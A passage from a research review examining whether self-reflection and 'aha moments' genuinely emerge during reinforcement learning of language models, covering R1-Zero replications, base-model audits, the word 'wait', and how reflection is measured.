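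The Llama-3.1-8B base model in SimpleRL-Zoo, by contrast, developed longer responses and more verification with only a correctness reward, so the model family alone can't explain the failure. The runs differed in training settings as well as instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues used a KL penalty and set PPO's λ to 0.95, which makes each token's advantage depend more on the value model's predictions than λ = 1 does. Hu and colleagues found that KL penalties slowed the growth in length and that λ = 0.95 made training less stable. Either setting could have contributed, but no one has isolated the cause of the failure.

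A length bonus does not reliably produce reflection. When Zhou and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned model an extra reward of 0.001 per token, it repeated trivial statements about the image until it reached the length limit, and accuracy hardly changed. Ye and colleagues saw similar repetition in many cases. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions raised their model's MATH-500 score from 50.6 to 70.2 percent. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for effort and creativity as judged by GPT-4o, added only 3.2 points.

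The kind of fine-tuning also affects how the model reasons later. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the model showed less enumeration and verification late in reinforcement learning than the base model did without fine-tuning.

### Changes in the open recipes

The open projects modified the algorithm enough that their curves no longer describe plain GRPO. The DAPO team reached 30 percent on AIME 2024 with the plain version and 50 percent with five changes, which they added one after another:

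- Ignoring responses that hit the length limit, instead of punishing them, added 6 points.
- A higher upper clip limit added 2.
- A graded penalty for responses close to the limit added 3.
- Averaging the loss over tokens instead of over responses added 1.
- Replacing zero-advantage groups with useful ones added 8.

Each figure depends on the changes already in place, so a different order might give different shares.

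Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half the groups in their batches had zero advantage. After each pass through the data, they removed problems that the model had solved in every rollout but kept those it had never solved, since these might become solvable later. Hu and colleagues instead filtered out problems with a zero pass rate before training. These choices affect whether a jump can appear, because a model can't suddenly start solving a problem after a long plateau if the developers have removed that problem.

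Staged training can itself cause abrupt changes. In SRPO, the reward fell when the team added programming problems after 840 steps of mathematics, because the model had not yet trained on code. The reward then rose steadily. Someone who saw only the reward curve might mistake the drop for the start of a collapse.

Some later open work starts from models already trained to reason. *JustRL* uses a simple recipe to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28 to 58 percent on AIME 2024 over 4,000 steps. But that model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so the run can't show how a model first develops long reasoning. OLMo-3's zero-RL runs are more useful for that question because the pretraining data are public as well.

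### From small runs to large ones

Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. The only other starting models in the first table are Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math. Zeng and colleagues call the Qwen models "kinda special" in their slides. They suspect that synthetic data in Qwen2.5's pretraining gave the base models their ability to follow instructions and reflect. A smooth rise in a Qwen run may therefore reflect what the model had already learned, and a different base model could behave differently under the same training.

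The replications also cover a narrow range of tasks. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with only a correctness reward, its responses grew longer during training on mathematics but not during training on programming. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only on code produced short answers with little explicit reasoning. RLVR therefore does not always lengthen responses, even within one model family.

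Some of the behavior comes from the prompts. Hu and colleagues tell the model to think before answering, and their prompt ends by opening the thinking section. Zhou and colleagues add "Let me solve this step by step." R1-Zero was also prompted to reason before answering, so the comparison with DeepSeek is fair in that respect, but neither set-up shows what a base model would do without such a prompt.

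The groups also show their main training curves without the variation across random seeds. Several average 16 or 32 answers per problem, which makes each score more precise but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The DAPO team warns that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences in outcome. A jump at step 680 in one run and smooth word counts in another could both be partly due to chance.

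Small runs can still disprove a general rule. Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew longer without more verification, which is enough to show that length is not a reliable sign of checking at any scale. But small runs can't establish that reflection grew smoothly in R1-Zero, which has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in these replications. Size may matter, as the comparison of the two Ring-Zero models suggested.

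## What models already do before reinforcement learning

A reflection word that becomes more common during reinforcement learning can look new on a chart even if the base model already used it. To check whether a behavior is new, researchers have sampled base models, traced behaviors back to pretraining, and altered base models to see how this affected later training.

### Reflection at "epoch 0"

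The first of these audits, a pilot study known as oat-zero, appeared on February 7, 2025, thirteen days after the SimpleRL announcement. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 problems from the MATH training set to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families. They sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures (a higher temperature makes sampling more random), or 40,000 responses per model. They then searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", which they verified by hand. They left out "wait" because a model may also write it when hallucinating.

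All the models the team lists except Llama-3.1-8B wrote such phrases at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 models did so most often. The team also gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the problem that the SimpleRL announcement had used to illustrate self-correction, and the base model already corrected itself.

Much of this reflection didn't help. Some responses confirmed a right answer or repaired a wrong one, but others replaced a right answer with a wrong one or kept rechecking without reaching an answer. Liu and colleagues call these unhelpful kinds superficial self-reflection. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflection phrases occurred in responses that ended with a wrong answer. That count overstates how often reflection fails, because the model gets most questions wrong anyway, solving only 33 percent of MATH-500 with the same prompt format.

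Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, the number puzzle from TinyZero. A wrong answer in the right format received a reward of 0.1, and a correct answer received 1. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish and format its answers, and its responses became shorter. Then it began to retry more often, and both correct answers and response length increased. They conclude that training turned superficial reflection into effective reflection. But they don't report the success rate of retries before and after step 88, so the increase in correct answers may have come only from more attempts.

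### The base model behind R1-Zero

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, which, unlike the models above, is the one DeepSeek started from. They ran it on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt. To reduce false alarms, they combined a strict phrase list with judgments by GPT-4o-mini. The phrase list alone flagged "check again" in a response that was only stepping through values of k, and GPT-4o-mini alone flagged a solution that was only moving on to the next multiple.

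The base model produced reflective text before reinforcement learning. In one response it wrote "Aha! I can use this", and in another, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A third response proposed rechecking the problem's conditions. These responses closely resemble the passage that DeepSeek presented as an aha moment.

These examples don't show how common reflection was. The audit counts a problem if at least one of its eight responses reflects, which makes a rare behavior look frequent. If each response had an independent 5 percent chance of reflecting, about a third of the problems would count. The results also depend on the choice of phrases and settings. In this second audit, Llama models often wrote "think again", although oat-zero had listed no reflection phrases for Llama-3.1-8B.

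R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, and its correct responses were about eight times as long. To test whether reflection was associated with accuracy, Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero reflected in at least one of eight responses and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these problems, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Comparing responses to the same problem controls for problem difficulty, but it could still hide a benefit if the model reflects mainly after making a mistake.

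The prompt can create an apparent jump, according to the same paper. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five math benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0 percent with R1-Zero's prompt. The team then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three prompt formats. The starting scores differed widely, but with suitable training problems all three runs reached about 40 percent. Part of a steep early rise can therefore come from the model recovering an ability that an unfamiliar prompt had disrupted.

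### Correcting errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, studies when reflection arises during pretraining, which an audit of a finished base model can't show. It tests 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and a faulty chain of thought, added "Wait," and let the model continue. In one set of tests, stronger models had planted the errors, and in the other, the checkpoint had produced the faulty reasoning itself.

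The model recovered from a planted error at least once in 231 of 240 checkpoint and task-set pairs (40 checkpoints, six task sets), and from an error of its own at least once in 154. One success is a low bar, but accuracy on planted errors also rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 across tasks. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens already continued one faulty solution by pointing out that 42.6 is not a whole number.

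The models had more difficulty correcting their own errors, partly because the researchers kept only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. On the math problems, the correlation between accuracy and compute fell from 0.84 to about 0.3. The models still acknowledged errors explicitly more often as compute increased, with a correlation of 0.75, so they improved more consistently at acknowledging errors than at correcting them.

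Since the researchers supplied the word "Wait,", they also tested its effect. On one set of math problems they compared it with no added text and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy improved over pretraining even with no added text. For "Wait," alone, the results fit a simple mixture:

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b,

where e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error, a is the accuracy after the added admission of a mistake, and b is the accuracy without added text among responses that don't mention an error. The added word helps when it leads the model to admit the mistake, and otherwise does little.

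Essential AI counts every correct answer as reflection, so a model that solved the problem afresh without mentioning the error would count. The cases of explicit reflection are more convincing, because the classifier that identified them was right at least 95 percent of the time when checked against human labels. It missed between 24 and 39 percent of the real cases, so the true rate of explicit reflection is probably higher.

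In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of fully trained models from several families. Models without fine-tuning on long reasoning often recovered within the same response, sometimes without mentioning the error. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning models amplify traits already present in models without such fine-tuning.

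### Priming Qwen and Llama

If reinforcement learning amplifies what a base model already does, changing the base model should change the outcome. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this on Countdown with two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores and went through 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per problem. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent accuracy and Llama at about 30 percent.

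The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the responses:

- Verification compares a result with what the problem requires.
- Backtracking gives up an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting picks an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining starts from the target number and works back to the given ones.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama did. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 showed them less often than the small Qwen model and rarely backtracked.

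Gandhi and colleagues then primed the models by briefly fine-tuning them before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown problems using prescribed combinations of the behaviors, and each priming set held 1,000 examples. One control set left out the reasoning, and another replaced it with placeholder tokens of the same length. A further set contained only solutions with wrong answers that still showed all four behaviors.

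| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B | Result after reinforcement on Countdown |
|---|---|
| None | About 30 percent |
| Solutions with all four behaviors | Matches or exceeds unprimed Qwen |
| The same behaviors, wrong answers only | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholders of matching length | About 30 to 35 percent |
| Further pretraining on math text rich in the behaviors | Comparable to Qwen |
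| Further pretraining on math text with few of them | Limited improvement |

The wrong solutions worked as well as the correct ones, so Llama could improve without correct answers to copy. It needed a way of searching that sometimes succeeded, because the reward could then select the successful attempts. The placeholder control also rules out length alone as the cause. But Claude is a much stronger model, and even its failed solutions may have taught Llama useful arithmetic and layout along with the four behaviors.

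The pretraining experiment addresses part of that objection. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the behaviors. They then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama came close to Qwen only when trained on the group rich in the behaviors.

Reinforcement learning amplified only some of the behaviors in the priming data. After priming with all four, Llama backtracked and verified more during reinforcement learning but used subgoals and backward chaining less. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may favor other behaviors, since Countdown rewards trying many combinations. Their claim that the behaviors are necessary is too strong outside this game. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the larger Llama-3.1-8B had no priming, yet it doubled its average math accuracy and began to verify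 more.

Liu and colleagues also found that further pretraining helped Llama-3.2-3B, although they chose the data for its mathematical content, not for these behaviors. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's average on five math benchmarks from 3.3 to 6.8 percent. After two rounds of additional math pretraining, it reached 20.7 percent. Mathematical knowledge probably matters more on those benchmarks than on Countdown, which needs only arithmetic.

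The shift in Qwen at step 30 looks like amplification of behaviors that were present before reinforcement learning. In the oat-zero run, which used the same base model and the same game, responses began to lengthen at step 88. The shift occurred in both runs, but its timing depends on the set-up, since the two groups used different algorithms and settings.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They counted every spelling, mostly in responses to MATH-500 problems, and considered a model to use the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. As the R1-Zero section noted, 17 of the 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models below this threshold stayed below it. The table gives examples of these runs, along with models that acquired the word in other ways.

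| Model | Training | MATH-500 in percent | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 to 91.4 | 0 to under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL | 21.4 to 75.8 | 0 to under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, General-Reasoner | Zero-RL | 71.2 to 79.0 | Under 0.01 to 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8 to 89.5 | Under 0.01 to 3.25 |
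| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1 to 35.7 | 0.04 to 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3 to 84.9 | 5.07 to 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8 to 76.4 | 4.95 to 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and the distilled DeepSeek model both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with zero-RL, used the word only 4 times in 2.4 million tokens, while the DeepSeek model, fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, used it often. Other developers had fine-tuned 14 models on such traces, starting from models that did not use the word. Thirteen of the 14 began using it, and the other opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

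Qwen2.5-32B's starting accuracy in this study is 10.8, 35.8 or 50.4 percent, depending on the prompt format, so part of the largest accuracy gains reflects the prompt. Kou and colleagues also excluded released models whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to matching, but including them changes the count only slightly, to 22 of 23 runs.

OLMo-3 provides the clearest evidence of when a model starts to use "Wait". *Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's report, describes successive stages of pretraining, mid-training and extension to longer texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in mid-training. The frequency of "Wait" stayed at or below 0.04 per 1,000 tokens throughout pretraining, then jumped to 4.03 during mid-training, which accounted for less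 than 2 percent of the training tokens. The likely source is the reasoning traces in the mid-training data. But mid-training also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from almost nothing to 35.7 percent, and no one has repeated the stage without the traces to test whether they caused the jump in "Wait".

The exception is General-Reasoner, a released zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the word appeared between 0.14 and 0.37 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the sampling settings, so the increase doesn't depend on a single evaluation setup. It usually began a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. In their own GRPO run from the same base, the rate reached 0.08 per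 1,000 tokens at steps 100 and 200, then fell back to 0.03. Reinforcement learning can therefore make Qwen3-4B use the word more often, but whether the increase lasts depends on the training recipe.

### One recipe multiplies the word and another erases it

The rise in OLMo-3's use of "wait" also depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no KL penalty. "Wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting rate, compared with 1.58 times at the same step of the released run. The missing KL penalty is unlikely to explain the difference, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that OLMo-3's standard reinforcement learning stage has no KL penalty either. The two recipes differ in other ways, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

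The model's use of "wait" also changed during the released run. The base model put a comma after the word in 89 percent of cases and the final model in 37.5 percent, with most of the drop between steps 1,000 and 1,900. On one problem that the model solved at three points in training, the word appeared 10, then 16, then 36 times. The base model used it to question a result ("Wait, is that correct?"), while the final model also used it to restate a value that was already right ("Wait, 2 is 2/1."). In a test with injected errors, described in the next section, the word still followed errors more often than correct steps.

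To test directly where the word "Wait" comes from, Kou and colleagues taught it to a model that did not use it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not occur once in 3.1 million tokens, although they had predicted that reinforcement learning would make it more common. By then, accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

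Almost half the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training favored shorter ones. That pressure doesn't seem to be the only reason "wait" disappeared, because it happened again when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. In that run, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's responses got stuck in loops. If "wait" appeared more often in those low-reward responses, GRPO would have made it less likely everywhere. Kou and colleagues haven't tested that explanation.

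Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite when they primed Llama with backtracking, which survived reinforcement learning and grew stronger. Backtracking gives the model another attempt at the target in Countdown, whereas the transplanted "Wait," was a sentence opener that the researchers could replace with "Next," without changing the rest of the solution. Adding a behavior to the base model doesn't guarantee that it lasts, because the behavior also has to accompany success under the particular task and training recipe.

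### Reflecting without writing "wait"

Liu and colleagues found reflection in Qwen2.5 models before training, while Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the same family before or after it. Both can be right, because Liu and colleagues' oat-zero study deliberately ignored "wait" and searched for phrases such as "recheck". OLMo-2 checkpoints could also correct errors after researchers added "Wait,", but the finished 7-billion-parameter base model wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that models which rarely reflect in writing still have distinct internal activity in contexts that call for reflection. Adjusting that activity made reflection more or less frequent without further training.

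Based on GPT-4o's labels, Mistral-Small-24B was the best candidate for a real transition among the replications. Yet Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the trained model, and the few genuine ones came after the final answer. If the labels are right, the model learned to check its work using words other than "wait". But automated labels can be wrong. One of the two judge models that Kou and colleagues tested produced labels with the opposite trend to human labels.

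The released DAPO model writes "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens, so Kou and colleagues consider the example of reflection in the DAPO paper an isolated case.

Base models can reflect, but that doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes their reflection more useful. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that fine-tuned models can copy phrases such as "Let me recheck", but that only models trained by reinforcement learning reliably change wrong answers and keep right ones. It cites an experiment in which the rate of successful correction stayed at 3 to 5 percent after fine-tuning on more examples of it. This is consistent with the base-model audits, which found many reflections that didn't help. It fits less well with the recoveries from planted errors, although models may notice mistakes in supplied text more easily than their own.

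The evidence on "wait" is limited because most of it compares existing models that differ in data, size and training recipe at once, and each released series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. The 18 zero-RL runs cover Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with rewards for correct final answers. R1-Zero is much larger. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote "wait" at least once in Liu and colleagues' samples, so the late spikes in R1-Zero's use of the word could have grown from rare use in the base model. However, no one has published how often the base model writes it.

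## Measuring self-verification and backtracking in written reasoning

Reflection can seem to increase or decrease during a training run depending on how researchers measure it. Kou and colleagues applied several measures to the same zero-RL run of OLMo-3, and some rose while others fell.

| Measure | Base model | After zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ten reflective words, per 1,000 tokens | 13.7 | 25.8 |
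| "Wait" alone, per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Revisions per 100 sentences, judged by Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| Share of sentences that revise something, judged by Qwen2.5-7B in a small audit | 26.0 percent | 12.9 percent |
| The same share, judged by people in that audit | 1.3 percent | 15.9 percent |

The audit compares the base model with step 1900, while the other rows compare it with the end of the run. The keywords from SimpleRL-Zoo increased the most in frequency, to 5.6 times their starting rate.

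### Counting words

A keyword count is easy to repeat because it needs only the responses and a list of words, but the lists differ widely. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), which studies why reasoning models overthink, uses only "Wait" and "But" for English. The word "but" often joins two clauses without any second thoughts. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses thirteen families of phrases, including "scratch that", "I misread" and "dead end".

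Even after adjusting for length, the measured increase in "wait" depends on the unit used. By step 400 of the OLMo-3 run, its rate had risen 1.58-fold per token but only 1.43-fold per sentence, because sentences had become about a tenth shorter. Sampling temperature had a much larger effect. Over the whole run, the rate per token rose 2.5-fold at temperature 1.0, while at 0.6 it rose 15-fold, from 5.1 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, 29 percent of the final model's responses hit the length limit, and some of these may have repeated the same text.

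Response length doesn't show whether a model reconsidered anything, and counting set phrases can miss reflection that is worded differently. To check, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had people read 100 math responses that contained none of the phrases they search for, and the readers found no changes of strategy. But zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, which is roughly the rate at which the full method detects such changes in the same model. The method could therefore be missing as many changes as it finds.

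### Judgments by models and people

A judge model reads a response and classifies whether it contains a revision. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's procedure, GPT-4o judges only responses that contain one of the phrases. To count as a revision, a response must show both an explicit sign of reconsideration and a material change, such as rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Uncertain cases count as having no revision. The judge receives at most the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning, so it can't detect later revisions.

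When shifts are rare, two judges who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At one checkpoint, GPT-4o gave the same label under differently worded instructions 98.8 percent of the time. If 2.5 percent of the labels are "yes", chance alone would produce 95.1 percent agreement, so κ is about 0.75. This is good agreement, but it only shows that GPT-4o is consistent with itself.

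Six volunteers labeled 20 responses to check GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o agreed well with their majority vote (κ = 0.79), while pairs of volunteers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42). People evidently differ about what counts as a change in thinking. Twenty responses are too few to show whether GPT-4o makes the same kinds of errors on responses from early and late in training.

Kou and colleagues checked for that problem in the audit shown in the table. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed 60 sentences from the two checkpoints and agreed on a label for each. The researchers then weighted the sample to represent all sentences. Revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent by the human labels but fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent by Qwen2.5-7B's labels. A second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave results similar to the human ones, with a rise from 1.5 to 12.9 percent.

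The problem was hard to see from ordinary agreement scores. Qwen2.5-7B's κ against the human labels was 0.64, not far below the 0.71 of the judge that got the trend right. But its errors were concentrated in the base model's text. Even if it caught every real revision there, it must have wrongly flagged at least 25 percent of the other sentences to flag 26.0 percent overall. At step 1900, it wrongly flagged at most about 15 percent. Because the judge's false-positive rate changed over the course of training, no single correction factor would fix the curve.

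The audit is small, and the 95 percent interval for the human figure of 15.9 percent runs from 4.4 to 36.0. The annotators decided each label together, so the audit doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the result is a good reason to validate a judge at the start and end of a run before trusting the trend in its labels. GPT-4o's labels in SimpleRL-Zoo, the main evidence that Mistral-Small-24B learned to verify and backtrack, need the same check.

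### Inserting an error

Another approach avoids judges by creating cases where the right reaction is known. Kou and colleagues took the correct opening steps of a solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had each checkpoint of the OLMo-3 run continue both versions and recorded whether a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appeared within two sentences.

The hit rate H is the share of faulty openings after which a marker appears, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct openings after which one appears. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines them into two numbers:

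d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is zero if markers are equally common after correct and faulty steps, and it grows as markers distinguish the two more reliably. The criterion c falls as markers become more common overall.

For "wait" alone, the base model had a hit rate of 47.1 percent (z = −0.07) and a false-alarm rate of 19.9 percent (z = −0.85), so d′ was 0.77 and c was 0.46. After zero-RL, the hit rate was 73.7 percent and the false-alarm rate was 25.4 percent, so d′ rose to 1.29 and c fell to 0.01. For all revision markers together, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24, which implies that the hit rate rose from about 57 to 78 percent while the false-alarm rate rose only from 34.7 to 37.8 percent.

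The model therefore wrote these words more readily and placed them more accurately. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that reinforcement learning would weaken the connection between the words and actual errors. Since the base model already reacted to errors, the result fits amplification, though accuracy improved as well as frequency.

A "wait" is still weak evidence that the preceding step is wrong. If one step in ten contained an error, 21 percent of the steps followed by "wait" would be faulty at the base model's rates, and 24 percent at the trained model's rates.

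The test covers only arithmetic errors in text supplied to the model, and it counts a marker even if no successful correction follows. It also covers few training runs, and not all of them showed the shift. In OLMo-3.1 32B Think, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, d′ went from 0.97 to 0.86 and c from −0.20 to −0.05, so the markers became slightly less common and no more sensitive to errors.

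Kou and colleagues also tested whether the word "Wait" itself causes revisions. They inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps and compared the continuations. By the judge's labels, "Wait," increased revisions by 6.7 percentage points in the base model and by 15.3 points after zero-RL. But the judge detected only 27 percent of the revisions that people found in 40 of the continuations. An automatic check for changed values performed even worse, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the word causes revisions.

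### A formal definition of an "aha" moment

Most reports of an "aha" moment rely on a striking passage. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro replaced this with a definition that they could test across a training run. They apply it to a problem q and a checkpoint k, and all three of these conditions must hold:

1. **Prior failure:** at every earlier checkpoint, the chance of solving q is below δ₁.
2. **Prior stability:** at every earlier checkpoint, the share of responses to q with a shift in reasoning is below δ₂.
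3. **Performance gain:** at checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than δ₃.

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are adjustable, and each defaults to 0.125. With eight responses per problem, a prior success rate below 0.125 means no successes. The second condition makes this a test for a transition, because a problem on which the base model already changes course often won't qualify, even if useful changes later increase by a large amount.

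The third condition is weaker than it looks. In each of the five math examples that the paper prints, one of eight responses contained a shift, and only that response was scored as correct. The resulting gain of 87.5 points comes from a single success that might have happened without the shift. The scoring may also be unreliable, since one example prints −1/8 as the sum of two positive numbers.

Such events were very rare even under this lenient test. In mathematics, between 0.05 and 0.57 percent of problem-checkpoint pairs qualified at the thresholds that ranked best in a search, depending on the sampling temperature.

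### A million responses

In the same study, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured shifts in reasoning whether or not they met the formal definition. They trained three instruction-tuned models with GRPO and tested them every 50 steps on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way on a crowded grid. They collected 1,043,200 responses, sampling eight per problem at each of four temperatures.

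| Model and task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% | +3.3, not significant |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% | About 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 |
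| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 |

Overall, 6.31 percent of the responses contained a shift. About 70 percent of those shifts came from Rush Hour, a task the model almost never solved. Without it, the rate is about 2.8 percent. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that shifts did not become more frequent or start to help as training progressed.

In mathematics, responses with a shift were much less accurate, partly because models change course more often on hard problems. Among responses to the same problem, the accuracy gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank from 18 points to 8. This comparison could still hide a benefit if shifts mostly follow mistakes, as could Liu and colleagues' similar comparison for R1-Zero.

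To test reconsideration, the researchers asked the models to answer again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points in a smaller test, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.19.

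The paper's abstract links the benefit to high entropy, but the 8.41-point gain includes both confident and uncertain responses. In a somewhat larger set of responses, the most uncertain fifth gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8. Some of that difference may be statistical, because an unusually uncertain response is more likely to be wrong, so a new attempt at the same problem would tend to do better even without the added sentence. In a regression that controlled for the problem and the result of the first attempt, entropy had almost no relation to accuracy on the second attempt. The relation was strong in a smaller experiment with three other wordings, so the role of uncertainty is unsettled.

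### How far the negative result extends

The study is good evidence that GRPO can raise accuracy without making changes of strategy more common, but much weaker evidence about R1-Zero. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on math rose by only 4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, while R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME. A run that changes a model so little may end before new ways of reasoning become common.

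Response length is probably a bigger limitation. The math prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's responses grew to thousands. A model that has used most of its tokens on one approach has too few left to try another, so training under such a limit does little to reinforce switching approaches.

The math prompt also includes an instruction to repeat the steps if an error is found, and the crossword prompt includes the exact sentence to use when starting again. These instructions should have made shifts more common, which makes their low frequency more notable. But some shifts reflect the instructions. One of the printed crossword "aha" moments repeats a worked example from the prompt almost word for word, including the clue.

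d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1 as well, to see whether their findings hold for a large reasoning model. The text of the paper puts its rate of shifts on MATH-500 at 0 to 0.25 percent, but a table in the appendix puts it at about 5 percent. In this test R1 solved only about 54 percent of the problems. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's outputs reached 89.5 percent in Kou and colleagues' evaluation, so the set-up probably kept R1 from reasoning as it normally does.

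### Whether reflection changes the answer

Full-length responses from stronger models allow a more direct test of whether reflection is useful. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of math problems. A language model located each point where a response reached a possible answer, and everything after the first such point counted as reflection. People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94 percent of them.

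More than 90 percent of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Even a small gain from reflection can matter, since a model that improves from 85 to 88 percent accuracy has eliminated a fifth of its errors. The method also leaves out backtracking before the first answer, such as when the model abandons a hopeless approach halfway through. The results therefore show that rechecking a finished answer seldom changes it, but they provide little evidence about the value of changing course earlier.

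Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They cut off correct reasoning traces after each of the first six candidate answers and fine-tuned two models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection for only 0.3. This shows that more reflection and higher accuracy can appear together without one causing the other, though results from supervised fine-tuning may not hold for RLVR.

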